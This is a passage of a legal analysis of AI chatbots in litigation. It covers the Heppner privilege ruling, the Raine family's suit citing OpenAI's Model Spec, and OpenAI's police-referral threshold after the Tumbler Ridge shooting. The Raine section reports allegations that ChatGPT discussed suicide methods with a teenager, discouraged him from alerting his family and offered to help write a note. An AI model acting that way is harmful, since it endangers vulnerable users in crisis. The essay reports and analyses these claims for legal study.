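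Heppner's lawyers told the court only that he had used Claude "in 2025", after the subpoena. If he wrote his reports in the summer, Anthropic had promised not to train on them by default, but if he wrote them in October, his answer to a pop-up would have determined whether it could. Rakoff did not date the documents more precisely or say which setting Heppner had chosen, so his point about training may be wrong for some or all of the 31 documents.

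Rakoff's point about disclosure is stronger, though he shortened the clauses. Anthropic reserved a right to disclose data to regulators "as required by law", a phrase he left out, but the same sentence also mentions responding to their requests and assisting investigations. The clause on litigation allows disclosure when "permitted or required by law". Since the law permits more than it requires, he could fairly read that clause as allowing disclosure without a subpoena.

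A diligent user could have worked out which version of Anthropic's policy applied on a given day, because the company keeps old versions online and, as Wheeler notes, emailed users about the August revision. But Rakoff described users as consenting to the policy without finding that Heppner had read any version of it. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a 2026 report by a group of its members, objects to that description. The group argues that companies generally write privacy policies as one-sided notices because privacy law requires them, and that telling people about a practice is different from getting their agreement to it.

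### The critics and the best reply to them

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner should have lost. Curl is a law student at Harvard, and Kshirsagar directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. They point out that a printout of a Google search for "securities fraud defense strategies" does not become privileged when a man hands it to his lawyer. A conversation about his case with a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer would not be privileged either. They think Rakoff should have stopped after deciding that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

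Curl and Kshirsagar mainly object that Rakoff let a company's standard terms settle whether a conversation was confidential. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology services have similar terms, so the same reasoning could strip protection from almost anything a client drafts or stores online. The American Bar Association, by contrast, lets lawyers send and store client information through such services if they take reasonable precautions, and it has extended that approach to lawyers' use of generative AI. Curl and Kshirsagar also find the opinion inconsistent, because Rakoff treated Claude as software when he asked whether it could be a lawyer but as a third party when he asked whether Heppner had kept the conversation confidential.

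They worry most about clients with little money. A client who can pay for a human interpreter, at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant, at $300 to $500, keeps the privilege when that person helps with a case. A poorer client who uses a chatbot to translate or organise records for a lawyer may lose it under terms that "few users read and no user negotiates". They want courts to ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged conversations, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

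Part of this criticism goes too far. Once Heppner's lawyers had argued that the documents contained their own advice, Rakoff had to address waiver, because that argument did not depend on whether Claude is a lawyer. But he could have ruled more narrowly, for instance by holding that Heppner had offered no evidence that he took any step to protect the advice.

*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the ruling. It replies to two other critics, the former Michigan chief justice Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper, whose company builds AI for courts. McCormack and Klapper had argued that using Claude is like using a word processor in the cloud, and that a machine cannot testify or decide to betray a secret. Langan and colleagues concede that cloud companies have similar terms, but they think training makes the difference. Researchers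 have got language models to reproduce parts of their training data, including substantial portions of copyrighted books from one version of Claude. If a company trains on what users type, a distinctive fact from one person's conversation could in theory appear in an answer to someone else. Langan and colleagues write that this risk may be very small but is hard to call zero.

That difference between a chatbot and an email service is real, but it gives little support to the ruling in Heppner's case. Langan and colleagues quote Anthropic's January 2026 policy, which took effect after Heppner's arrest. The version that Rakoff cited ruled out most training on conversations. The New York City Bar Association also points to research showing that models mostly memorise text repeated many times in their training data. One client's notes would appear once at most, so another user would be extremely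 unlikely to extract them.

The stored record of the conversation seems to be the more serious risk. Under its August 2025 update, Anthropic may keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they do not opt out of training. A court can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. But email providers keep records too, and clients do not lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. A chatbot user's position is worse mainly because the user is usually not talking to a lawyer.

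### How other courts have ruled

On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft court papers, and the company demanded to see the conversations. Patti held that the work-product doctrine protected them. As Mukhi and colleagues explain, a litigant waives that protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Patti thought typing into ChatGPT was neither, since AI programs "are tools, not persons". He did not analyse OpenAI's privacy policy, according to ACEDS's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?*

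Magistrate Judge Braswell in Colorado agreed with him in March, in *Morgan v. V2X*, another employment case with a self-represented plaintiff. She reasoned that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all confidentiality just because Google can access their messages. She accepted that AI companies collect and store what users type, but held that a person may still reasonably expect some privacy.

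The plaintiff had received confidential documents from the company he was suing, and Braswell barred the parties from putting such material into any AI service unless its provider had promised by contract not to train on it or disclose it. A company's terms therefore still affect what a litigant in her court may do. But unlike Rakoff, she chose which terms mattered and told the parties before they acted.

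Two state judges followed with rulings within a day of each other in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court protected a company's ChatGPT conversations even though it had lawyers. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result largely to the Texas rule, which covers material a party prepares for itself. Dorfman still made the company hand over pages that were not work product and identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

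The New York case, *Assini v Hayward* (2026), tested whether a company's access to a conversation opens it to discovery. The plaintiffs, citing *Heppner*, subpoenaed OpenAI directly for a self-represented defendant's prompts and ChatGPT's answers. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena. She gave little reasoning of her own, but quoted *Morgan* at length and found it persuasive.

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* "the lone outlier". By June 2026 four rulings had gone the other way, but all four concerned work product. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by disclosing a communication to any outsider, whereas work product stays protected if it is disclosed to someone who is not an adversary and is unlikely to pass it to one. The facts also differed, since Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers but did not consult them about using Claude. The courts could therefore all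 be right about their own cases. *Morgan* and *Heppner* do disagree on one point, whether a user who knows that a company stores conversations can still reasonably expect them to stay private.

The appeals court above Rakoff had addressed a similar question in 2024, in *United States v. Maher*, a decision Rakoff did not mention. Google's software had matched a file in Ryan Maher's Gmail account to a known image of child sexual abuse, and the police opened the file without a warrant although nobody at Google had looked at it. The government argued that Google's terms, which warned users that it might review their content, had removed any claim he had to privacy. The court held, in a passage that Curl and Kshirsagar quote, that the terms "did not extinguish" his reasonable expectation of privacy "as against the government". It upheld the conviction anyway, because the police had acted in good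 faith.

*Maher* would not have saved Heppner's claim of privilege, because it concerned the Fourth Amendment, which determines when the police need a warrant. The FBI had a warrant to search Heppner's home, and his lawyers did not challenge it. Privilege can keep even lawfully seized material from prosecutors, but a client may lose it by confiding in a friend who has no connection to the police. *Maher* does undermine the inference that users can expect no privacy because the company may look at their material. A New Jersey decision that Curl and Kshirsagar also cite is closer to Heppner's case because it concerned privilege. The state's supreme court held that an employee who used a personal email account on a work computer kept her privilege despite the employer's policy on monitoring internet use.

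Lawyers have responded to *Heppner* by advising clients about chatbots' terms of service. More than a dozen large American firms warned clients about public chatbots, according to The Next Web's *A US judge ruled that a fraud defendant's AI chats with Claude* (2026). One of them, Sher Tremonte, now tells clients in its engagement contracts that sharing its advice with a chatbot could destroy attorney-client privilege. Firms also recommend private AI services whose terms rule out training on users' data or disclosing it, usually those sold to businesses.

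### When breaking a website's terms could be a crime

American courts had already considered how much legal force a website's terms should have, in cases where defendants risked prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms define who is authorised, anyone who breaks them may be committing a federal crime.

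Prosecutors in Los Angeles used this theory to prosecute Lori Drew of Missouri. In 2006 she helped create a profile on the social network MySpace for an invented 16-year-old boy, which she and others used to befriend Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbour. Megan killed herself after receiving a message that the world would be a better place without her. Missouri brought no charges, but MySpace had its servers in California, and its terms required truthful registration details. A jury convicted Drew of a misdemeanour.

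Judge George Wu threw out the conviction in *United States v. Drew* (2009). He reasoned that people do not expect a breach of contract to be a crime, and that the statute did not specify which breaches of which terms would count. The prosecution's theory also let a website's owner define the offence. It would have covered someone who lied about their height on a profile, or a parent who used MySpace to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies, since the terms forbade advertising.

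In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to register fake job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex, but the sites' terms forbade false accounts. The academics sued to establish that the research would not be criminal. Judge John Bates in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms does not violate the Act. Such terms are long and change often, so they give users poor warning of what is criminal. Bates also objected that the government's reading would in effect turn every website operator into a legislature.

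The Supreme Court settled most of the matter in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his reason for searching it did not matter under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied mainly on the statute's wording. She added that the government's reading would criminalise a vast amount of ordinary behaviour, such as sending a personal email from a work computer, and would make guilt depend on how a private employer phrased its policy. In a footnote, the court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits without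 a technical barrier.

### Whether the same reasons apply to privilege

Some of these reasons do not apply to privilege. Wu relied on the constitutional rule against vague criminal laws, which protects people from punishment under rules they could not understand. Losing a privilege is not a punishment, even if it helps the prosecution. Barrett was interpreting a statute, whereas federal judges develop the law of privilege themselves. Courts also generally resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, but they read privileges narrowly, against the person claiming them, because a privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court.

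Bates's objection to private lawmaking is also weaker here. MySpace's terms set rules for users, and the prosecutors wanted to punish a user for breaking them. Anthropic's privacy policy mostly described what Anthropic might do with a conversation. A judge deciding whether a conversation was secret can reasonably ask what the recipient was free to do with it, as the judge would if the recipient were a friend.

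The problem of notice applies here, and it may be worse for privilege, because confidentiality depends on what the client intended and could reasonably expect. A policy that Heppner never read is poor evidence of his intentions. If he did read a version, its promise about training might have led him to expect more privacy than Rakoff thought possible.

Barrett's worry about private drafting applies here too. If training on conversations helps destroy their confidentiality, as Rakoff thought, then Anthropic weakened its users' legal position in September 2025 by changing a default setting. It is hard for courts to avoid relying on a company's terms to some extent, because a service that promises not to disclose anything is more confidential than one that reserves the right to. But a judge can learn very little from a sentence saying that a company will obey the law, since every company must.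 If such sentences counted against users, as the New York City Bar Association warns they could, people would lose protection whenever a provider was honest about the limits of confidentiality.

Heppner most resembles the cases Wu and Barrett decided in the breadth of its rule. Both judges rejected a reading that would have made ordinary internet users criminals, and a rule that standard terms defeat confidentiality would threaten anyone who writes to a lawyer through a commercial email service. Courts can avoid that result by treating the terms as one piece of evidence, alongside the type of account, the user's settings and who could actually see the conversation. Heppner's own conversations would still not have been privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer. But if he typed in any of his lawyers' advice, the court would have needed more than a footnote to decide whether that advice stayed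 privileged.

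## A model specification as evidence of fault: Raine v. OpenAI

In *Heppner*, prosecutors cited Claude's constitution to argue that no one should mistake the chatbot for a lawyer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, cite OpenAI's Model Spec to argue that the company knowingly made a dangerous product.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he confided in it about his anxiety, and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege, in a case that no jury has heard, that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in, and offered to help him write a note. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability,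 under which a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care.

The original suit accused OpenAI of rushing its GPT-4o model to market without enough testing. In October 2025 the family's lawyers rewrote the complaint to focus on the company's rules for the model. *News Alert* (2025), the summary that accompanied Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, describes the change as a shift from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". This could affect the damages, because California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

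### The three versions of the rule

According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI at first told ChatGPT to refuse all discussion of self-harm. They say it dropped that rule on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and weakened its safeguards again on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. They argue that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged. The documents support some of these claims.

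In the earliest text, a set of guidelines dated July 2022, OpenAI listed self-harm among the kinds of "inappropriate content" that called for "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Fortune (2023), describing the guidelines at the time, also reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for such content. But OpenAI defined the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts of self-harm. That definition covers a response to someone who asks for encouragement to hurt himself, but not every response to someone who writes that he feels hopeless. The lawyers' claim that the guidelines ruled out "any discussion" of the subject therefore goes further than the wording.

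The lawyers also treat the guidelines as if they were the model's program. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that human reviewers used such guidelines to rate sample answers, and that the model generalised from their ratings. In a blog post published the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and "to shift into supportive, empathic language". If that is right, flat refusal ended more than a year before the lawyers say it did. OpenAI was a defendant describing its own conduct, but it published the post two months before the lawyers made the argument that the post undercuts.

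The Model Spec replaced the guidelines in May 2024. In the passage the lawyers quote, OpenAI wanted the assistant to let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources. It also wrote that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". That clause is the family's best evidence because the passage makes no exception for a conversation that has itself become dangerous.

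It is less clear whether the Spec abolished refusal. In one paragraph, Edelson PC writes that OpenAI eliminated the refusal rule in May 2024. In another, it says the Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", and in a third it dates the removal to February 2025. The first two statements are easiest to reconcile if ChatGPT still had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but would talk with users who brought up their distress.

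The May date may also matter less than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the document as a first draft that drew on documentation already in use and was meant to guide researchers and trainers. GPT-4o came out five days later, too soon for a new text to have shaped much of its training. If OpenAI's trainers had been following the same instruction for months, the internal documents would be better evidence than the published Spec and could help either side.

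The February 2025 version is still online, so anyone can compare it with the complaint. The lawyers are right that OpenAI (2025) left self-harm out of its list of "disallowed content" and dealt with it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". But that heading also contains a separate rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the lawyers are wrong to suggest that the model had little more than advice to be careful. OpenAI gave the rule platform-level authority, so neither users nor business customers can override it. In the accompanying example, a user asks about ways to end his life. In the approved answer, the assistant declines, expresses concern and gives a crisis line. OpenAI marks an answer that lists methods as a violation. The same heading also covers the rule against helping someone who says he wants to build a bomb, so a rule's placement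 there doesn't make it optional.

The complaint mentions the "must not" sentence but dismisses it as ineffective. *News Alert* says that OpenAI had weakened the prohibition to a duty to take care and try to prevent "imminent" harm, and that ChatGPT could therefore help as long as death was not happening at that moment. The self-harm rule is not limited to imminent harm. Imminent danger matters only because the assistant must then always advise the user to get immediate help.

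By February OpenAI had strengthened the instruction about staying in the conversation, so that the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". The lawyers call this an unresolvable contradiction with the ban on enabling self-harm. On paper OpenAI had resolved it, because the instruction is in a section with only user-level authority, which ranks below the ban. The examples also show that OpenAI was worried about the assistant turning away from the user. In one answer marked as a violation, the assistant says that it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic. An assistant can refuse to discuss methods of self-harm without abandoning the person who asked, but the text can't show whether OpenAI could train a model to do both reliably over months of conversation.

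One example in the Spec helps the family more than the headings do. The complaint cites an open letter from September 2025 in which clinicians recommended a standard reply to any expression of suicidal thoughts. Under their recommendation, ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, then direct the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had marked as a violation a similar reply in which the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line. OpenAI evidently wanted the assistant to respond to the user's feelings first. The family can argue that this preference for warmth kept a vulnerable boy talking to a machine, and at least some clinicians seem to favour the blunter approach.

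### Whether ChatGPT followed the Spec or broke it

The lawyers summarize the February text as three instructions: acknowledge the user's emotion, reassure him and continue the conversation. They argue that ChatGPT was following these instructions from OpenAI when, in an exchange from Adam's last weeks, it allegedly validated his reasons for wanting to die and offered to help him write to his parents.

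The three steps leave out a good deal, including OpenAI's instructions to the assistant to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to guide users towards help. The replies quoted in the complaint do neither, so if the quotations are fair, ChatGPT broke the Spec.

In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The complaint also compares two sets of test results for GPT-4o. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers asked a single question, but its score fell to 73.5 percent in longer conversations.

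The family's lawyers call this explanation "a distraction". A model's failure to follow a good rule suggests poor testing, which the complaint also pleads, but a bad rule that executives chose on purpose could support punitive damages. The lawyers do not have to choose between the two theories yet.

The family's lawyers must also connect the specification's text to what happened to Adam. His use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. The lawyers attribute the increase to the February revision, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same figures without it. Training records would show when and why GPT-4o's behaviour changed, and the family can demand them from OpenAI before trial.

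### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to a Bloomberg report in Carrier Management. OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that went back years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the family had quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

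In its filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It pointed to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to Sky News' *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* (2025), OpenAI also cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid bypassing safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

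Defendants usually list every defence they might want in their first answer, because they can lose any they leave out. The filing therefore does not show how hard OpenAI will press the point at trial.

OpenAI's defence does not require an enforceable contract, because the company offers its terms as evidence of how it meant people to use the product. Judge Rakoff similarly used Anthropic's privacy policy as evidence of what Heppner could expect. OpenAI's terms would be weak as a contract here, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and Adam's parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, were not parties to his agreement with OpenAI.

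The parental consent term is also weak in practice, because a parent who doesn't know about an account can't refuse consent to it. The Raines allege that OpenAI did nothing meaningful to verify users' ages, and the company introduced parental controls only after they sued. OpenAI can argue that the term put users on notice, but it would have to explain why it expected a 16-year-old to act on that notice.

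### One text for the user and another for the model

OpenAI's usage policy forbids people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its Model Spec sets out how ChatGPT should respond when users bring up these subjects. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, the approved answer to a user who asks about methods ends with "I'm here to listen," which invites the user to keep talking.

The two texts can be reconciled, because one can forbid users to do something while the other tells the model how to respond when they do it. OpenAI made roughly this division when it introduced the Spec. It gave the example of a shoplifter who poses as a shopkeeper to learn about common shoplifting techniques, and called this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", a matter for the usage policies and possibly for action against the account. A user who describes suicidal feelings may not have broken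 the policy, since telling ChatGPT about them is hardly using it "for" suicide.

But this reconciliation weakens OpenAI's defence. A company that drafts sample answers for suicidal users has foreseen that they will write to its chatbot, so it will struggle to call such use "unforeseeable". OpenAI could still argue that it did not foresee a user who worked around the safeguards, but that argument depends on what Adam typed.

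OpenAI also had the means to enforce its policy. According to the complaint, its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents. If a company keeps serving a customer after hundreds of signals that he is breaking a rule, a jury may doubt that the rule really limited how people could use the product.

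### How courts treat a defendant's own rules

In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution a reasonable person or company would have used in the same position. The defendant's internal rules are usually admissible on that question but seldom conclusive.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court explained why an organisation's own safety rules are admissible as evidence. An organisation that adopts a safety rule has made an informed judgment that the precaution is practical and compatible with its work. The jury may consider that judgment, but it may also conclude that reasonable care required less or more than the rule did.

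The Indiana Supreme Court limited how juries may use a company's own rules in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat Wal-Mart's manual as evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and that people should be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal duties.

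In both cases the plaintiffs complained that employees had broken a rule that was in force, whereas the Raines mostly complain that OpenAI replaced a rule. A discarded rule is weaker evidence of what care requires, because the company may have learned better since. But it is good evidence that the company could have acted differently, because it did so while the rule was in force.

OpenAI's own rules can only help a jury estimate the standard of care, but a statute can set it. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Four of the other suits against OpenAI allege that it violated California's criminal law against aiding suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

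### Product liability and foreseeable misuse

Strict product liability depends more on the product than on how careful its maker was. California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines rely on both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

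A maker that forbids a use may still be liable for the resulting harm if that use was foreseeable. Carmakers, for example, must design for crashes because they know that crashes happen, even though drivers aren't supposed to crash. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A jury can still reduce damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. OpenAI's terms are more likely to help it reduce damages than to defeat the claim, although jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a boy in crisis.

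Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI's old guidelines become evidence that a safer design was available. The plaintiffs' lawyers point out that ChatGPT still refused outright to reproduce copyrighted material, so OpenAI knew how to build a refusal. OpenAI can reply that refusing to supply song lyrics harms no one, while "I can't answer that" might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Neither version of the rule is enough to determine whether a refusal would have that effect, so experts will have to testify about it.

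All of this assumes that ChatGPT is legally a product, which OpenAI could dispute. If a court treated it as a service, the strict liability claims would fail, and the family would depend more on negligence, where the company's internal rules matter most.

### The incentive to write less down

If plaintiffs can use a company's safety rules against it, lawyers may advise companies to write fewer of them. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 people in crisis talk to each of four chatbots. A chatbot fails when it gives dangerous help and a family sues. The family wins 20 percent of the time when it has no written rule to show the jury, and 60 percent of the time when it has one.

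| Developer | Failures | Chance that a family wins | Successful suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no rule and does little | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Writes a strict rule and mostly meets it | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Writes a strict rule and often misses it | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| Trains to the same standard as the second developer but writes no rule | 200 | 20% | 40 |

In any single trial, the second developer looks worse than the first, although its product is five times safer, because the jury sees a strict promise next to a transcript of the chatbot breaking it. Over all the suits, it still does better because its product fails less often. The third developer does worst, even though its product is slightly safer than the first one's, but the law may be right to penalise a rule that exists mainly on paper. The fourth row is the worrying one, because that developer takes the same care as the second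 but faces a third as many successful suits just by leaving no document for a plaintiff to find.

The example exaggerates the advantage of having no written policy. A developer can hardly train a model without written guidelines for its reviewers, and courts can order it to hand those over. By now a company that offered the public a chatbot with no policy on suicide would look careless, and a plaintiff could use the omission as evidence and show the jury competitors' policies. Written rules also help defendants, since OpenAI can use the February 2025 Spec to show that it prohibited the conduct the Raines describe. The limit that the Indiana court set in *Wright* is partly meant to protect companies that set themselves higher standards than the law requires. Some states have also begun to require developers to publish safety documents, which leaves them no choice about whether to write them,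 as the section on California explains.

A more realistic danger is that a company keeps its rule but makes it vaguer, writing "should try to" instead of "must". Companies already consider legal risk when they draft these rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), for example, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Vague wording carries its own risk, though, since the Raines' lawyers present OpenAI's softer wording as proof that the company stopped caring about safety.

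Their argument could also discourage companies from revising strict rules that turn out to be mistaken. Even if flat refusals harm people in crisis, a developer that replaced them with something better would have created a record that a lawyer could describe as the removal of a safeguard. Its best protection is to record its reasons and evidence when it makes the change. OpenAI's published texts contain little of either on self-harm.

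The law gives more protection to companies that tighten their rules after an accident. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Spec, after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. California does not let plaintiffs use such later precautions to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

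The Raines' suit is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431 among California's coordinated proceedings, which let one judge manage similar suits from different counties. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego.

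National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts and others that it reinforced delusions. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that the motion to coordinate the suits described eight, of which only *Raine* and *Lacey* concern minors. The parental consent defence will therefore not arise in the other six. The text of the Model Spec could matter in every coordinated suit, and a ruling on how a jury may use it would affect many families. At the end of February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file several new cases.

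No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the Model Spec can serve as evidence of fault, or on whether a user's breach of OpenAI's terms is a defence. The families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. A federal court has let a separate suit continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. The ruling was procedural and addressed neither question.

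## A company's threshold for calling the police: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Raines complain that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages and nobody told them. In another case, OpenAI's staff read the flagged conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. The staff had a rule for deciding whether to tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT but did not report her. On 10 February 2026 she shot dead eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself.

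### The decision in June 2025

An automated system flagged the account because of conversations about gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account for breaking the policy, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for a referral.

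About a dozen employees looked at the case. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that also represents the Raines. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company also discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

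Published accounts word the threshold differently. The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote of planning instead of risk. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes a "credible or imminent plan". These differences could change whether the company calls the police. Someone who talks for days about shooting people may be a risk without having a plan, and a credible plan for next year may not count as imminent.

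American prosecutors have since charged a man with helping Van Rootselaar, and they say the two began discussing the attack in November 2025. If she had no definite plan in June, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, and the complaint is about the rule itself.

O'Leary came close to conceding that. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account. Global News asked exactly when the criteria changed and got no answer. If OpenAI changed them in the autumn of 2025, it could have reviewed recently banned accounts while Van Rootselaar was still preparing.

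### Why the choice was OpenAI's

No Canadian or American statute appears to have required OpenAI to report the account, but both countries' laws permit some reports. Canada's federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It also lets a company tell the authorities when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone is about to commit. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what certain online services may reveal about their users' messages. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

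It is unsettled whether the American statute covers chatbots. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge suits in San Francisco, found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the statute as a reason to keep the attacker's conversations sealed.

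The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold resembles the emergency language in these laws, and a cautious lawyer might well have chosen it for that reason. But the laws only cover when a company may disclose information, not when it should. OpenAI set its own criterion for that, so a company in San Francisco decided whether the police in British Columbia would hear about a local teenager. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC calls this a "governance gap" and argues that restricting access to chatbots would not close it.

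A report might have been useful to the police, who did not know what Van Rootselaar had typed. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, and on one visit they had seized guns, which they later returned to the lawful owner. OpenAI presumably knew none of this. But the police already had reasons to worry about her, so nobody can be sure that a report would have changed what they did.

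### What ministers demanded and what OpenAI changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if changes did not come quickly, "the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported. The ministers made their demands publicly and threatened legislation, unlike the London police, who had emailed Meta privately about a song.

O'Leary replied two days later that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, direct distressed users to local helplines, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. She said it would also work with the government on its referral criteria. She promised to be transparent about reports to the police but gave no figures for how many accounts OpenAI reviews or refers.

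In March Solomon asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to reconsider whether the RCMP should see each message the company had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In effect, the minister was asking OpenAI to apply its new rule retroactively to an unknown number of people, most of whom had presumably done nothing. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" in a post quoted by Newsday.

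The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). It would also create a Digital Safety Commission. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

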